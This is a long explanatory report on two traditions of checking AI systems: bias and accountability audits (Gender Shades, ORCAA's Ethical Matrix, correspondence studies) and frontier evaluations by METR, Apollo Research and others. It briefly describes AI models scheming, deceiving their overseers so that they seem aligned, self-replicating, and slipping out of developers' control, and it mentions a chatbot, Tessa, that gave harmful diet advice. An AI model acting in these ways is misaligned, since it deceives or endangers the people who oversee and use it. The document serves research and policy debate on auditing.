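# Bias Audits and Dangerous-Capability Evaluations: Two Separate Traditions of Checking AI Systems

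## What the two traditions are and how each began

People outside the companies that build AI systems check those systems in two ways. An *accountability audit* examines whether a system already in use, such as software that screens job applicants, treats people unfairly, and who is responsible if it does. A *frontier evaluation* tests whether one of the most advanced AI models could do severe harm, for instance by attacking computer networks, or tends to act against its developer's intentions.

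ORCAA, a consulting firm run by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, did an accountability audit of HireVue, which sells a candidate-screening service to employers. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), a survey of the auditing field, reports that ORCAA assessed HireVue's documentation and interviewed people inside and outside the company. In 2024 Apollo Research, an organisation founded in London, tested OpenAI's model o1 before its public release. Apollo's main worry is *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer or user did not give it. Apollo claims in *About Apollo* that in the same year it published the first evidence that frontier models can do this.

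In this report, *auditors* are people who do accountability audits and *evaluators* are people who do frontier evaluations. Others don't always use the words this way. Apollo, which does frontier evaluations, said when it introduced itself in 2023 that it hoped to become an "external auditor" of AI companies.

### What "audit" meant first

Early audits in this field were experiments, unlike audits in accounting. They compared matched pairs of applicants who differed, as far as possible, only in the trait being tested. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) credits the original audit studies to economists in the research unit of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, who devised them in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. Lecture slides from Penn HCI, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, start the history earlier, with anti-discrimination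 law in 1960s Britain.

In a correspondence test, researchers write two or more résumés with equal education and experience, put a name such as Emily on one and Lakisha on another, and randomly assign them to employers. A gap in replies measures discrimination by race. In an in-person audit, hired testers apply for a job or a mortgage face to face. This can reveal discrimination that a written application would not provoke, but two people always differ in more than race, and a researcher who expects unfair treatment might subtly produce it. Because the results often serve as evidence in discrimination suits, researchers kept the designs, as Sandvig and colleagues put it, "so simple that even a lawyer or judge can understand them".

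These studies depend on deception. Landlords and employers never agree to take part, many of the published studies mention no debriefing, and innocent people lose time on applicants who do not exist. Scholars have accepted this because the evidence matters so much, but they are less forgiving of deception in other research. In 2001, a Columbia business professor studying customer service sent New York restaurants false letters about food poisoning. His dean called it "an egregious error in judgment", and the owners of two dozen restaurants sued.

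Sandvig and colleagues wanted to apply the method to software. They open with SABRE, the reservation system that American Airlines owned and travel agents used. American's staff had noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, so they chose sorting criteria that favoured American's flights. The airline's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that this preferential display was the competitive reason for building the system. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board required reservation systems to disclose their sorting criteria to anyone who asked.

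The housing studies estimated how common discrimination was, and no single landlord mattered much. Applying the method to platforms shifted the focus to individual companies. A study of web search is in practice a study of Google, which held as much as 98% of the market in some countries. Sandvig and colleagues concluded that algorithm audits would be more like investigative reporting than a survey, and that the companies under study would fight back.

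They sketched five designs: reading the code, asking users what a platform shows them, writing a script that queries the platform repeatedly (a scraping audit), creating fake accounts with chosen traits (a sock-puppet audit), and recruiting many real people as testers. They thought reading the code was unlikely to work, because no programmer writes a line that tells the machine to discriminate, and the behaviour of a large system depends on its data as much as on its code. Scripts and fake accounts risked prosecution under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. They preferred human testers, partly because hiring people to do the same work as a program appeared to be legal.

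### The auditors

Academic work was already under way in 2013, when Latanya Sweeney found that Google's advertisements were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones. Penn HCI lists her study among the early audits of AI. Sandvig and his co-author Karrie Karahalios later took the method back to housing. With Asplund, Eslami and colleagues, in *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets*, they built fake online profiles tied to particular demographic groups, because the online market had no equivalent to the established practice for testing landlords offline. A group at Northeastern University publishes its data and code on a site called *Auditing Algorithms @ Northeastern*. Metaxa, Park and colleagues, including Sandvig and Karahalios, surveyed the method in *Auditing Algorithms* (2021).

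By then the literature was large enough for a systematic review, Bandy's *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), which treats auditing as a diagnostic tool within a wider effort towards "algorithmic justice". As the literature grew, the word *audit* also became less precise. In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) note that some writers use it for a technical check of compliance and others for a targeted test in the social-science sense. They also ask what separates an audit of Twitter, the platform that researchers have studied most, from other research on it. Their answer is that an audit compares a system's performance with expected behaviour as part of a broader process of accountability, which excludes experiments that nobody could use to hold anyone to account.

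The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), which Joy Buolamwini launched in 2016, grew out of a graduate project at MIT in which face-analysis software struggled to detect her face. The software had no trouble with lighter-skinned classmates and immediately recognised a face she drew on her palm. She finished the project in a white mask and told the story in a TED talk. Gender Shades, her paper with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, then showed large gaps in accuracy by gender and skin type in commercial face-analysis products.

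AJL combines research with art, including Buolamwini's spoken-word piece "AI, Ain't I A Woman?". It wants to raise public awareness, equip campaigners, give the people whom AI harms most a say, and push researchers, companies and lawmakers to prevent the harm. It also wants accountability beyond companies regulating themselves, though it says it aims to end harmful practices "rather than name and shame". Companies did resist, as Sandvig and colleagues had expected. AJL says that Amazon tried to discredit its peer-reviewed findings and that more than 70 researchers defended them.

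O'Neil announced her firm, O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), on 22 July 2016 in *Auditing Algorithms* (2016), a post on her blog, mathbabe. The firm then had a web page and a legal filing but no clients. She planned to start it as a consultancy and, if all went well, grow it into a formal auditing firm with open methods and toolkits. Two months later she published *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a book on how automated scoring increases inequality.

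The post shows how unformed the craft was. O'Neil was reading about a technique that economists call Oaxaca's decomposition, which splits a gap between two groups into two parts. If one group earns less than another, part of the gap may come from worse *attributes*, such as fewer years of schooling, and the rest from worse *coefficients*, meaning that a year of schooling brings this group less money. The formulas assume a linear regression, but O'Neil thought the distinction useful for any scoring system, since an auditor should care both about which inputs a credit score uses and about how it weighs them. She also noted that with this and many similar tests, "we can detect problems but we don't learn how to address them."

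ORCAA now works for private companies and public agencies, with a special interest in hiring, insurance, credit, education and healthcare. Its stated mission is to help define accountability for algorithms and to protect people from their harms. It rejects a universal checklist, arguing that the same tool can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another.

### The evaluators

METR started as ARC Evals, a team led by Beth Barnes inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. The team announced on 19 September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and on 4 December it took the name METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. Between those dates it published a description of responsible scaling policies, in which a developer commits in advance to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable.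 According to METR, many developers have since adopted such policies.

METR's aims have narrowed a little since then. In February 2024 its home page, *metr.org*, described the work as assessing whether cutting-edge AI systems could pose catastrophic risks to society, and named Anthropic and OpenAI as partners. METR now says it studies the most advanced AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, "to understand whether their developers are on track to lose control of them". It has also piloted risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. For most of its history METR measured what agents can do, from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research, but more recently it has also studied whether they might do things that no human intended, and whether anyone would detect and contain them. According to a footnote on the same page, METR has removed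 the discovery of new security holes from its list of things AI would probably do some day, because AI can now do it.

Apollo Research announced its launch in 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Marius Hobbhahn led the initial team of eight. They believed that many routes to an AI catastrophe involve deception, where a model "outwardly seems aligned but is in fact misaligned" and hides this from the people overseeing it. They therefore set out to build a reliable way to detect deception, by testing how models behave and through interpretability research, which tries to infer a model's reasoning from its internal workings.

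In the announcement, Apollo said it expected sufficiently capable models to fool every behavioural test, so evaluators would eventually have to examine the model's internals. At the time, the team did not think interpretability was ready for the best models. It promised that if its tools proved inadequate, it would make this widely known and argue against developing and deploying potentially dangerous models. It also conceded that a team building tests for deception might accidentally build a deceptive model. To avoid this, it planned to test the ingredients of deception separately, such as whether a model has goals or understands its own situation, much as one can establish that someone has enough uranium for a bomb even if they cannot build one.

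Apollo also explained how it differed from ARC Evals, which was then examining a wide range of abilities, including whether a model could copy itself or acquire resources. Apollo planned to study a narrower range in more depth. Both teams wanted to find out what a model might do before it did it, whereas Sweeney and Buolamwini had examined products already on the market. Apollo hoped in particular to shift the burden of proof, so that developers would have to show that a model was safe, as makers of medicines and aircraft do.

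Governments do similar work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed.

### Audits, evaluations and the companies they concern

Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed the auditing field for the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL). They define an AI audit as a process in which an auditor evaluates a system against specific criteria and gives findings and recommendations to the company, the public or another body, such as a regulator or a court. They catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations with some connection to auditing, though Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute told them that "AI auditing isn't really a thing at this point". Of the 152 people who answered their questionnaire, 56 had taken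 part in an audit.

They sort audits by the auditor's relation to the company:

- In a **first-party audit**, a company's own staff check its system. Amazon gave up a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women, and the case made headlines in 2018 partly because companies rarely disclose such results.
- In a **second-party audit**, a contractor does the work. ORCAA's audit of HireVue is an example.
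- In a **third-party audit**, the auditor has no contract with the company and no obligation to it. The news organisation ProPublica did one when it analysed scores that courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that the scores wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones.

On the evaluators' side, Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR and Apollo Research, define *evaluation* broadly and *audit* strictly. An evaluation is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them. *Verification* means confirming that a particular claim is true. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. This is close to the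 accountant's sense of the word and far from its sense in the Emily and Lakisha résumé study. Under this definition, even a good test of one model is not an audit of the company that built it. They reserve *frontier AI auditing* for work by third parties with deep and secure access to non-public information, and they use "third-party" somewhat differently from AJL.

Their subject is the *frontier developer*. By their definition, AI is frontier if it is general-purpose and no more than a year behind the best systems on a broad set of tests. A developer is a company that trains such a model from scratch or significantly extends what an existing one can do. *Deploying* a system means making it available for direct, economically relevant use inside or outside the company. A company can deploy a system without having trained any model.

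In accountability audits, the *deployer* matters far more. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system on people, whether or not it built the system, such as an employer that screens applicants with HireVue's software. Brundage and colleagues leave out companies that only deploy or integrate other people's models, reasoning that developers control a model's basic abilities and that a fix to the model reaches every product built on it. They add that an audit of a company further down the chain is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model, and that high-risk settings will probably still need their own checks.

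## Three explanations of why they rarely meet

Auditors belong to the field of AI ethics and evaluators to AI safety, two research communities that seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied papers from twelve large conferences and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field.

People explain this separation in three ways. Some say the two groups do different jobs and have little reason to meet. Others say they do the same kind of work, but separate conferences, funders and university departments keep them apart. Critics of the technology industry blame money and power. Few of these writers set out to explain the separation, so their explanations come mostly from how they define their own work and criticise other people's.

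### They do different jobs

Brundage and colleagues deliberately place their audits "upstream", with developers rather than deployers. The harms they want to cover also differ from those a bias auditor usually looks for. They list deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as a model pursuing the wrong goal; theft of models or user data; and harmful social effects, such as addiction to AI. A biased model could perhaps count as unintended behaviour, but discrimination has no category of its own.

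Sharkey and colleagues at Apollo Research drew a sharper boundary in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2024), which concentrates on extreme risks and sets aside "nearer term, smaller scale risks (such as bias or fairness)". Their framework traces a system's effects on the world back through their causes: what the system does, what opportunities it has to act, what it is able to do, how it learned, and who decided to build and release it. Checking the earlier causes can reveal a danger before it does damage.

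This is why Sharkey and colleagues distinguish several senses of ability. A model's *absolute capabilities* are everything it could do in any circumstances, even if nobody is running it. Its *contextual capabilities* are what it can do now, with the tools it has. Its *reachable capabilities* also include what it could do with tools it might get for itself. For example, a model that can't add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web could find a calculator there, so adding them is one of its reachable capabilities.

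An evaluator who thinks this way asks about behaviour that perhaps nobody has seen yet. An auditor of a hiring tool mostly asks how the tool treats applicants, and can measure the answer against existing law. ORCAA's fairness framework, for instance, tests whether an algorithm complies with an anti-discrimination law. Sharkey and colleagues would prefer to check compliance with clear rules where they exist, but the rules for advanced AI are still emerging, so they count evaluations as a form of auditing.

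ORCAA's principles support the same division from the auditors' side. If an algorithm "isn't good or bad per se", as ORCAA puts it, an auditor can learn only a limited amount about a model's fairness before anyone uses it.

The argument that these are different jobs can be set out in four steps:

1. Discrimination arises when someone uses a system on people, and the same system may be fair in one workplace and unfair in another. An auditor therefore has to study a particular use.
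2. A catastrophe could begin inside the company that built the model, before any customer touches it, and people might be unable to undo it. An evaluator therefore has to study the model and its developer early.
3. People who study different things, at different times and for different clients, have little reason to work together.
4. So auditors and evaluators rarely meet because their work rarely overlaps.

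Both groups of evaluators give reasons for the second step. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can do harm even if its developer never releases it outside the company. Sharkey and colleagues warn that once a dangerous system has spread widely, protecting society from it becomes exceptionally difficult, if not impossible. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* supports the third step by recommending that different organisations specialise in different checks. For example, cybersecurity firms or even intelligence agencies might be best placed to audit a developer's security. By the same reasoning, specialists in discrimination should carry out the bias audits.

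The third step is still the weakest, because general-purpose models have brought the two kinds of work closer together. An employer can screen applicants with a tool built on a frontier model, and the tool's fairness depends partly on the model and partly on how the employer uses it. ORCAA already offers audits of generative AI. Inspectors who check successive stages of one product have good reason to share their findings. So the division of labour explains why different people do the two jobs, but not why they have so little contact.

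Sharkey and colleagues' boundary also involves a judgement about importance, because "smaller scale" is a ranking. They clearly don't regard everything they omit as trivial, since they also leave out autonomous weapons on the ground that these have narrow uses. But an auditor could dispute the ranking by answering that a hiring tool does harm on a large scale if enough employers buy it. To the extent that the ranking keeps the two groups apart, they disagree about priorities as well as doing different jobs.

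### They practise one craft

Roytburg and Miller compare what AI safety and AI ethics researchers study, and conclude that the barriers between the fields are "more social and institutional than they are intellectual". Ethics researchers ask for transparency so that people can understand decisions that affect them, and safety researchers work on interpretability, so both are trying to see inside opaque systems. Ethics researchers also want to know who is accountable for a system, while safety researchers want to know how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, and both are asking how humans can stay in charge. From this overlap, Roytburg and Miller infer that the researchers work apart mainly because they have separate conferences, funding streams and academic departments.

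As remedies, Roytburg and Miller want shared benchmarks, such as a test that a model passes only if it resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and also treats groups fairly. They want conferences to require papers to be co-written by technical and social scientists and to have mixed panels review them. They also think each field could use the other's tools. An auditor could use interpretability methods to look inside a system, and a safety researcher who wants AI to follow human values could borrow the methods that ethics researchers use to involve affected people in design. They addressed the paper to IASEAI, an association set up to unite safety and ethics, and noted that even its call for papers put the two fields in separate tracks.

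Co-authorship records can show that two groups are separate, but not why. Roytburg and Miller's own account of the cause is also less one-sided than their conclusion. They trace the separation to "deep-seated epistemic tensions over risk, evidence, and moral priority", which are intellectual differences, and they decline to say who is right. Their evidence therefore fits the weaker claim that the fields have enough in common to cooperate more than they do.

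Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that writing fixed standards for AI audits is actively harmful, because organisations produce many inconsistent standards that nobody heeds and soon go out of date. Both groups face this problem. Within a year, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's underlying model and added image handling and an image generator, so a standard written for the original product would have missed most of these changes.

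New abilities cause trouble for both auditors and evaluators. When image generators learned to put readable text into pictures, auditors might have needed to check them for biased language, previously a concern only with text models. When programmers linked several copies of a language model into AutoGPT, a program that pursues multi-step plans, a speculative risk became real, and no earlier audit of the model had tested for it. Changes outside a model can also create risks. A model that helps with programming might pose no biological risk until someone builds better software for designing organisms.

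Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board that would keep revising audit methods for both ethical problems and safety risks. They take the idea from aviation, nuclear power, medicine and accounting, where independent bodies set or enforce the rules. They also want auditors to examine how a company builds its systems, because tampered training data may leave no visible trace in a finished model, just as nobody can tell whether a drug is safe by looking at the pill. The same inspection could also help auditors concerned with ethics by revealing where the data came from and how the company treated the people who prepared it.

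A common board wouldn't remove the differences, however. Manheim and colleagues accept that different models and uses need different methods, and describe safety audits as the newer and less developed kind. They also complain that people treated unjustly by algorithms rarely have a say in writing standards. Someone would still have to decide who sits on the board and which harms it takes up first.

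Bogen, in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, offers a map that covers both traditions. Miranda Bogen leads a governance lab at a civil-society organisation, and she gave this account in a talk published by FAR.AI, an organisation that does AI safety research. Her team looked at what she estimates were hundreds of assessments from industry, academia and government, and sorted them along two axes. One is *scope*, meaning how narrowly the assessors define what they are looking for:

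- An **exploratory** assessment has no fixed boundaries. People with varied backgrounds poke at a system to see what goes wrong.
- A **structured** assessment works through a list of topics, which may come from a law, a company's priorities or human rights.
- A **focused** assessment examines one risk in depth, ideally including how people and institutions use the system.
- A **specific** assessment measures one thing or checks one claim that is either true or false.

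The other axis is *independence*, which roughly follows the split into first-, second- and third-party audits. Bogen, however, places a company's separate risk or audit staff in the middle with the contractors, rather than with the team that built the system.

Bogen's main example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires independent audits of automated hiring tools using a set measure of bias. She rates these audits as specific in scope and medium to high in independence. They let people compare employers, but they are poor at finding new forms of discrimination, and people dispute how much the chosen measure reveals. The broad exploratory tests that companies run on their own models before release are the opposite on both counts. They happen early enough for the company to fix what it finds, but the company is checking its own work. Bogen thinks each is useful for a different purpose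 and neither is enough alone.

She also describes a trade-off that applies to both traditions. Outsiders can speak freely, but they often lack the technical details or records that would show what a system did. Contractors can get more access but may have to accept restrictions in return.

On these axes, the audit of HireVue and the tests of o1 before its release would probably sit close together, because in each case an outside team examined a limited set of concerns with the company's cooperation. ProPublica's study of court risk scores would sit further towards independence. The axes don't separate auditors from evaluators, which suggests that the two groups face many of the same choices. But the axes leave out what the assessors are looking for and what would count as failure, so a tax inspection and a kitchen inspection could occupy the same point on Bogen's map despite being very different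 work.

Bogen's stronger evidence is about language. People agree that audits are important, she says, and then find at the end of a negotiation that "you only meant frontier models, I actually meant classifiers". (A *classifier* sorts cases into categories, such as applicants to interview and applicants to reject.) She doesn't consider herself traditionally part of AI safety, yet she sees a large shared interest in meaningful checks. Some of the distance between the two groups could come from using "audit" to mean different things. Better definitions would remove that part of the problem, but the groups could still want different laws.

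### Money and power keep them apart

Timnit Gebru, who worked with Buolamwini on Gender Shades, wrote an essay for *Wired* titled "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'". According to TIME, she lost her job as co-lead of Google's ethical-AI team in 2020 after refusing to take her name off a paper about large language models. The paper argued that bias in these models resulted from a choice to put speed before safety. Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute.

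On that reading, she objects to a particular kind of safety work and to effective altruism, the movement behind it. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) traces the movement to Peter Singer's utilitarian ethics, Nick Bostrom's studies of threats to humanity, and early work on the long-term effects of AI at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The article also reports that criticism of the movement has grown along with its wealth. Roytburg and Miller agree that effective altruism has heavily influenced AI safety and that it treats preventing human extinction as a long-term moral priority.

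The influence also works through personal ties. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation, Gebru's co-author on a paper about these movements recalls that Bostrom's institute shared offices for many years with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Gebru says she was primarily interested in the "eugenics angle" of the movement to build artificial general intelligence. Apollo Research announced its launch on the Effective Altruism Forum, which fits this picture of a close community. But sharing a forum or office doesn't show that donors dictate what anyone studies, and a risk may be real regardless of who funds the research.

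Roytburg and Miller cite Gebru's essay for what they call the *distraction argument*. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. The talent, money and attention available for problems with AI are limited.
2. Work on extreme future risks uses resources that would otherwise go to present harms.
3. Present harms are already happening and fall most heavily on marginalised people, whereas a catastrophe is improbable.
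4. So an overriding focus on catastrophe postpones justice for people whom AI is already hurting.

If the distraction argument is right, auditors have reason to see evaluators as competitors, and cooperating with them might make the wrong priorities look respectable. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) treat this argument as one of the three most popular objections to worrying about human extinction from AI. They reconstruct it without attributing it to anyone, because a critic may accept some of its premises and reject others.

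Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the second premise in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which examined how different accounts of AI's dangers affect what people worry about. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities. People who read dramatic warnings of catastrophe remained highly concerned about present problems. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

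The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes this as evidence that people who claim one worry about AI crowds out another are usually wrong, though this does happen. It also notes that Hoes called the catastrophic scenarios "sci-fi doom", so any bias she had probably ran against her own result.

The experiments are good evidence about public concern but much weaker evidence about money or careers. A reader can worry about both bias and extinction without worrying less about either, but a foundation can't spend the same money twice, and a graduate student can't write two theses at the same time. The second premise could still hold for funders and researchers, and only figures on grants and hiring could show whether it does.

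The third premise has also lost some force since critics first made the argument, because AI can now find new security holes, as METR acknowledges in its revised list. This ability doesn't show that extinction is likely, but it makes it harder to treat everything evaluators study as a distant concern.

Safety researchers have their own complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the *scoping argument*. Auditors and their allies often criticise whole systems of power, but an engineer may not know from a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" which part of a model to change or how to train it differently. An evaluator who needs a test by next month may therefore find little to use in the ethics literature.

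The scoping argument has some merit, and some critics on the auditors' side agree. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation sceptical of the technology industry, wrote in 2023 that broader "socio-technical" audits, which examine a system together with the people and institutions around it, tend to have vague benchmarks. But auditors have also produced exact measurements, such as the error rates in Gender Shades and the bias measure in Local Law 144. Many of the remedies they want, such as a city banning a use of face recognition or a regulator fining an employer, don't involve changing a model. The scoping argument is a fair objection to calls for unspecified engineering changes, but it has little force against proposals for laws.

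AI Now's larger concern is that audits can strengthen the companies they are supposed to restrain. By 2023 Microsoft, Google, Meta, IBM, Amazon and others had launched their own tools or programmes for checking AI. Industry lobbyists also supported voluntary frameworks, and a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce told a US House hearing in 2022 that it was premature to adopt prescriptive rules. AI Now thinks companies like audits because they regulate procedure. A company can document and test a system, absorb the cost and carry on with the same business, whereas a ban would force it to stop.

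Unclear standards make this easier. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to audit "systemic risks" to fundamental rights, which leaves auditors much discretion. Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm, proposed using its own methods where the law specified none. An auditor with that discretion can define the job around the problems that least threaten the client. AI Now contrasts this with inspections by regulators, such as the Australian competition authority's examination of the travel site Trivago. The inspectors in that case had a clear legal standard and could weigh the algorithm alongside other evidence, including what executives said.

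AI Now also objects that rules giving researchers access to company data can shift the job of finding harm from the company to academics and affected communities, who have far less money. The company may still decide who gets the data. In 2021, for example, Meta disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on Facebook. A narrow audit can also distract people from asking whether a system should exist at all, even if it works perfectly. Cathy O'Neil, who makes her living from audits, has said she would never audit Facebook, because its harms are too diffuse and systemic for an audit.

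Together with Gebru's charge, this suggests how money and power could keep auditors and evaluators apart, though none of it is specific to that gap and most of AI Now's examples concern auditors. Whoever pays for a check, or controls access to the system, influences what the check covers. Donors who care most about extinction pay for work on extinction, and companies prefer checks that don't interfere with their business. Researchers then depend on different patrons, and some may avoid colleagues whose work their patrons dislike. If this explanation is right, a joint conference wouldn't help much, because it wouldn't change the incentives.

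Evaluators do take the threat of capture seriously. Apollo Research lists false confidence and "safety washing", in which a check makes a company look safer than it is, among the limits of its own work, and says auditors' recommendations will improve safety only if regulators back them. Brundage and colleagues admit that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments. They want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe waiting periods when moving between auditing and industry, and they want to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. AI Now would probably regard these safeguards as just more procedure. Still, people in both traditions fear that companies will end up controlling the checks, which gives them a reason to work together.

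### Where the explanations disagree

Some evidence supports each explanation, and more than one could be true, but they imply different answers to five factual questions.

| Question | Different jobs | One craft | Money and power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the methods differ in kind? | Yes. Each group needs skills and data that are of little use to the other. | Mostly not. Techniques carry over with some adaptation. | They may or may not. Sponsors shape which methods people develop. |
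| Do access and publicity conflict? | The conflict is worse for people who test unreleased models than for those who study products in use. | Both groups face the same conflict and could share solutions. | Companies use access to keep critics quiet or shut them out. |
| Does funding sort people? | Funders follow the subject, so separate grants reflect separate work. | Separate grants keep apart people who would otherwise cooperate. | Funders steer people towards some harms and away from others. |
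| Are the networks really apart? | Yes, because few problems need both groups. | Yes, but people cross over when someone gives them the chance. | Yes, and the boundaries follow the money. |
| Is law joining the groups? | Laws give each group its own task. | Common rules bring the groups together. | Laws help only if they take control of scope and payment away from companies. |

The network question helps least in choosing among the three explanations, since all of them predict that the groups will be apart. The methods question is easier to test. If an auditor and an evaluator examined the same system and each found serious problems that the other had no means of finding, that would favour the view that they do different jobs. If either could have found most of the problems with a little training, that would favour the view that they practise the same craft.

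Funding is harder to interpret, since foundations might pay for separate work only because that is what researchers proposed. It would help to know what happens when one funder supports both kinds of research, or when a researcher switches funders and then subjects. Law may eventually provide a clearer test. If a statute required a company to undergo both kinds of check and the two teams still had nothing useful to tell each other, it would be hard to keep attributing the divide to separate conferences.

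## How a bias and accountability audit is done

The arithmetic of a bias audit is simple enough to do in a spreadsheet. The difficult part is deciding which use of the system to study, which outcome to count, where to get the data, and which differences between groups are justified.

### Choosing the use, the people and the outcome

ORCAA begins with one use of a system and asks for whom it could fail. *Dealing with High Impact AI* (O'Neil, 2023), a statement for a series of US Senate meetings on AI, described three steps. The auditor first establishes where, when and how people use the system, and what they decide with it. Next, the auditor asks each affected group how the system could harm or help them. Finally, the auditor measures these concerns as far as possible and decides which are most urgent.

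The answers go into a table that ORCAA calls the *Ethical Matrix*. Each row is a group of *stakeholders* (anyone the system affects, including the people who built it), and each column is a concern. In *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* (MIT Sloan Management Review), ORCAA's staff give the example of a payments company whose software looks for fraud, blocks suspicious payments and freezes the customers' accounts.

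| Stakeholder | The software blocks an honest payment | The software misses a fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Honest customers | Major problem | No concern |
| The company | Moderate worry: lost business and complaints | Harm |

The auditor colours a cell red if the stakeholder group could suffer serious harm or if the system would break a hard rule, such as a ban on discrimination. Yellow marks a lesser ethical concern, and green means the system serves the group well. The colour depends on how likely the harm is, how many people it would affect and how badly.

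Groups with different concerns get separate rows in the matrix. In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, a US nonprofit, took down Tessa, a chatbot on its website, after screenshots of harmful diet advice appeared on Instagram. ORCAA's staff later sketched a matrix for Tessa that gave visitors with eating disorders their own row, because bad advice could cause them to relapse. They think an audit would have prevented the failure, though they are judging in hindsight. They concede that an auditor can't find a representative for every view and that new concerns come up later, so they advise clients to keep revising the matrix.

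The choice of outcome can determine an audit's result before any testing. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted what each patient would cost, and hospitals and insurers had historically spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. With a closer measure of medical need, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those selected instead of 17.7%. An auditor who checked only whether the algorithm predicted costs accurately might have found little wrong.

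### Getting the data

Besides using invented applicants, scripts and fake accounts, auditors can build a test set with known right answers or analyse a company's records of real decisions.

Auditors can isolate the effect of race or sex by testing a system with invented applicants, but the results show only how it treats those applicants. Records show what happened to real people, who also differ in experience, income and much else, so a gap between groups is harder to interpret. Auditors usually need the company's consent or a regulator's order to get the records. US lenders analyse their own. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports that financial institutions under fair-lending laws have run algorithmic fairness programmes for decades, although very little is known about how these work in practice.

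### Gender Shades

The best-known audit in this field, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), required a new test set. It tested whether commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph worked equally well for everyone. Buolamwini and Gebru first labelled the people in two existing collections of faces by skin type. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, which the US government's standards institute had released as a geographically diverse set, and 86.2% of Adience, another standard collection. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A and 7.4% of Adience, so a product could misjudge every one of them and still score above 90% on either.

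"Gender Shades" used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. It used these portraits because governments publish them under permissive licences, the six parliaments had a high proportion of women, and the African and Nordic populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of human skin colour.

Buolamwini and Gebru labelled skin type instead of race, because racial categories vary between countries and people in one category can have very different skin. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-type scale that dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini, Gebru and a third annotator labelled the faces, and a surgical dermatologist gave the definitive skin type. For the analysis, types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker, partly because a label judged from a photograph can easily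 be off by one type. The annotators judged sex from names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance. They used only two sex labels because the products did, and Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that this fails to address transgender people.

In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They included Face++ because earlier research had found that face-recognition systems from Western and Asian countries tend to work better on their own populations. None of the companies said what data it had trained its product on or reported accuracy on the standard tests for this task. The table shows the share of faces whose sex each product misidentified.

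| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The products' overall accuracy ranged from 88% to 94%, but darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the people in the set, accounted for 61% to 72% of each product's errors. Face++ made far more errors on darker faces than on lighter ones overall, but breaking the results down by both skin type and sex showed that it was almost perfect on darker-skinned men.

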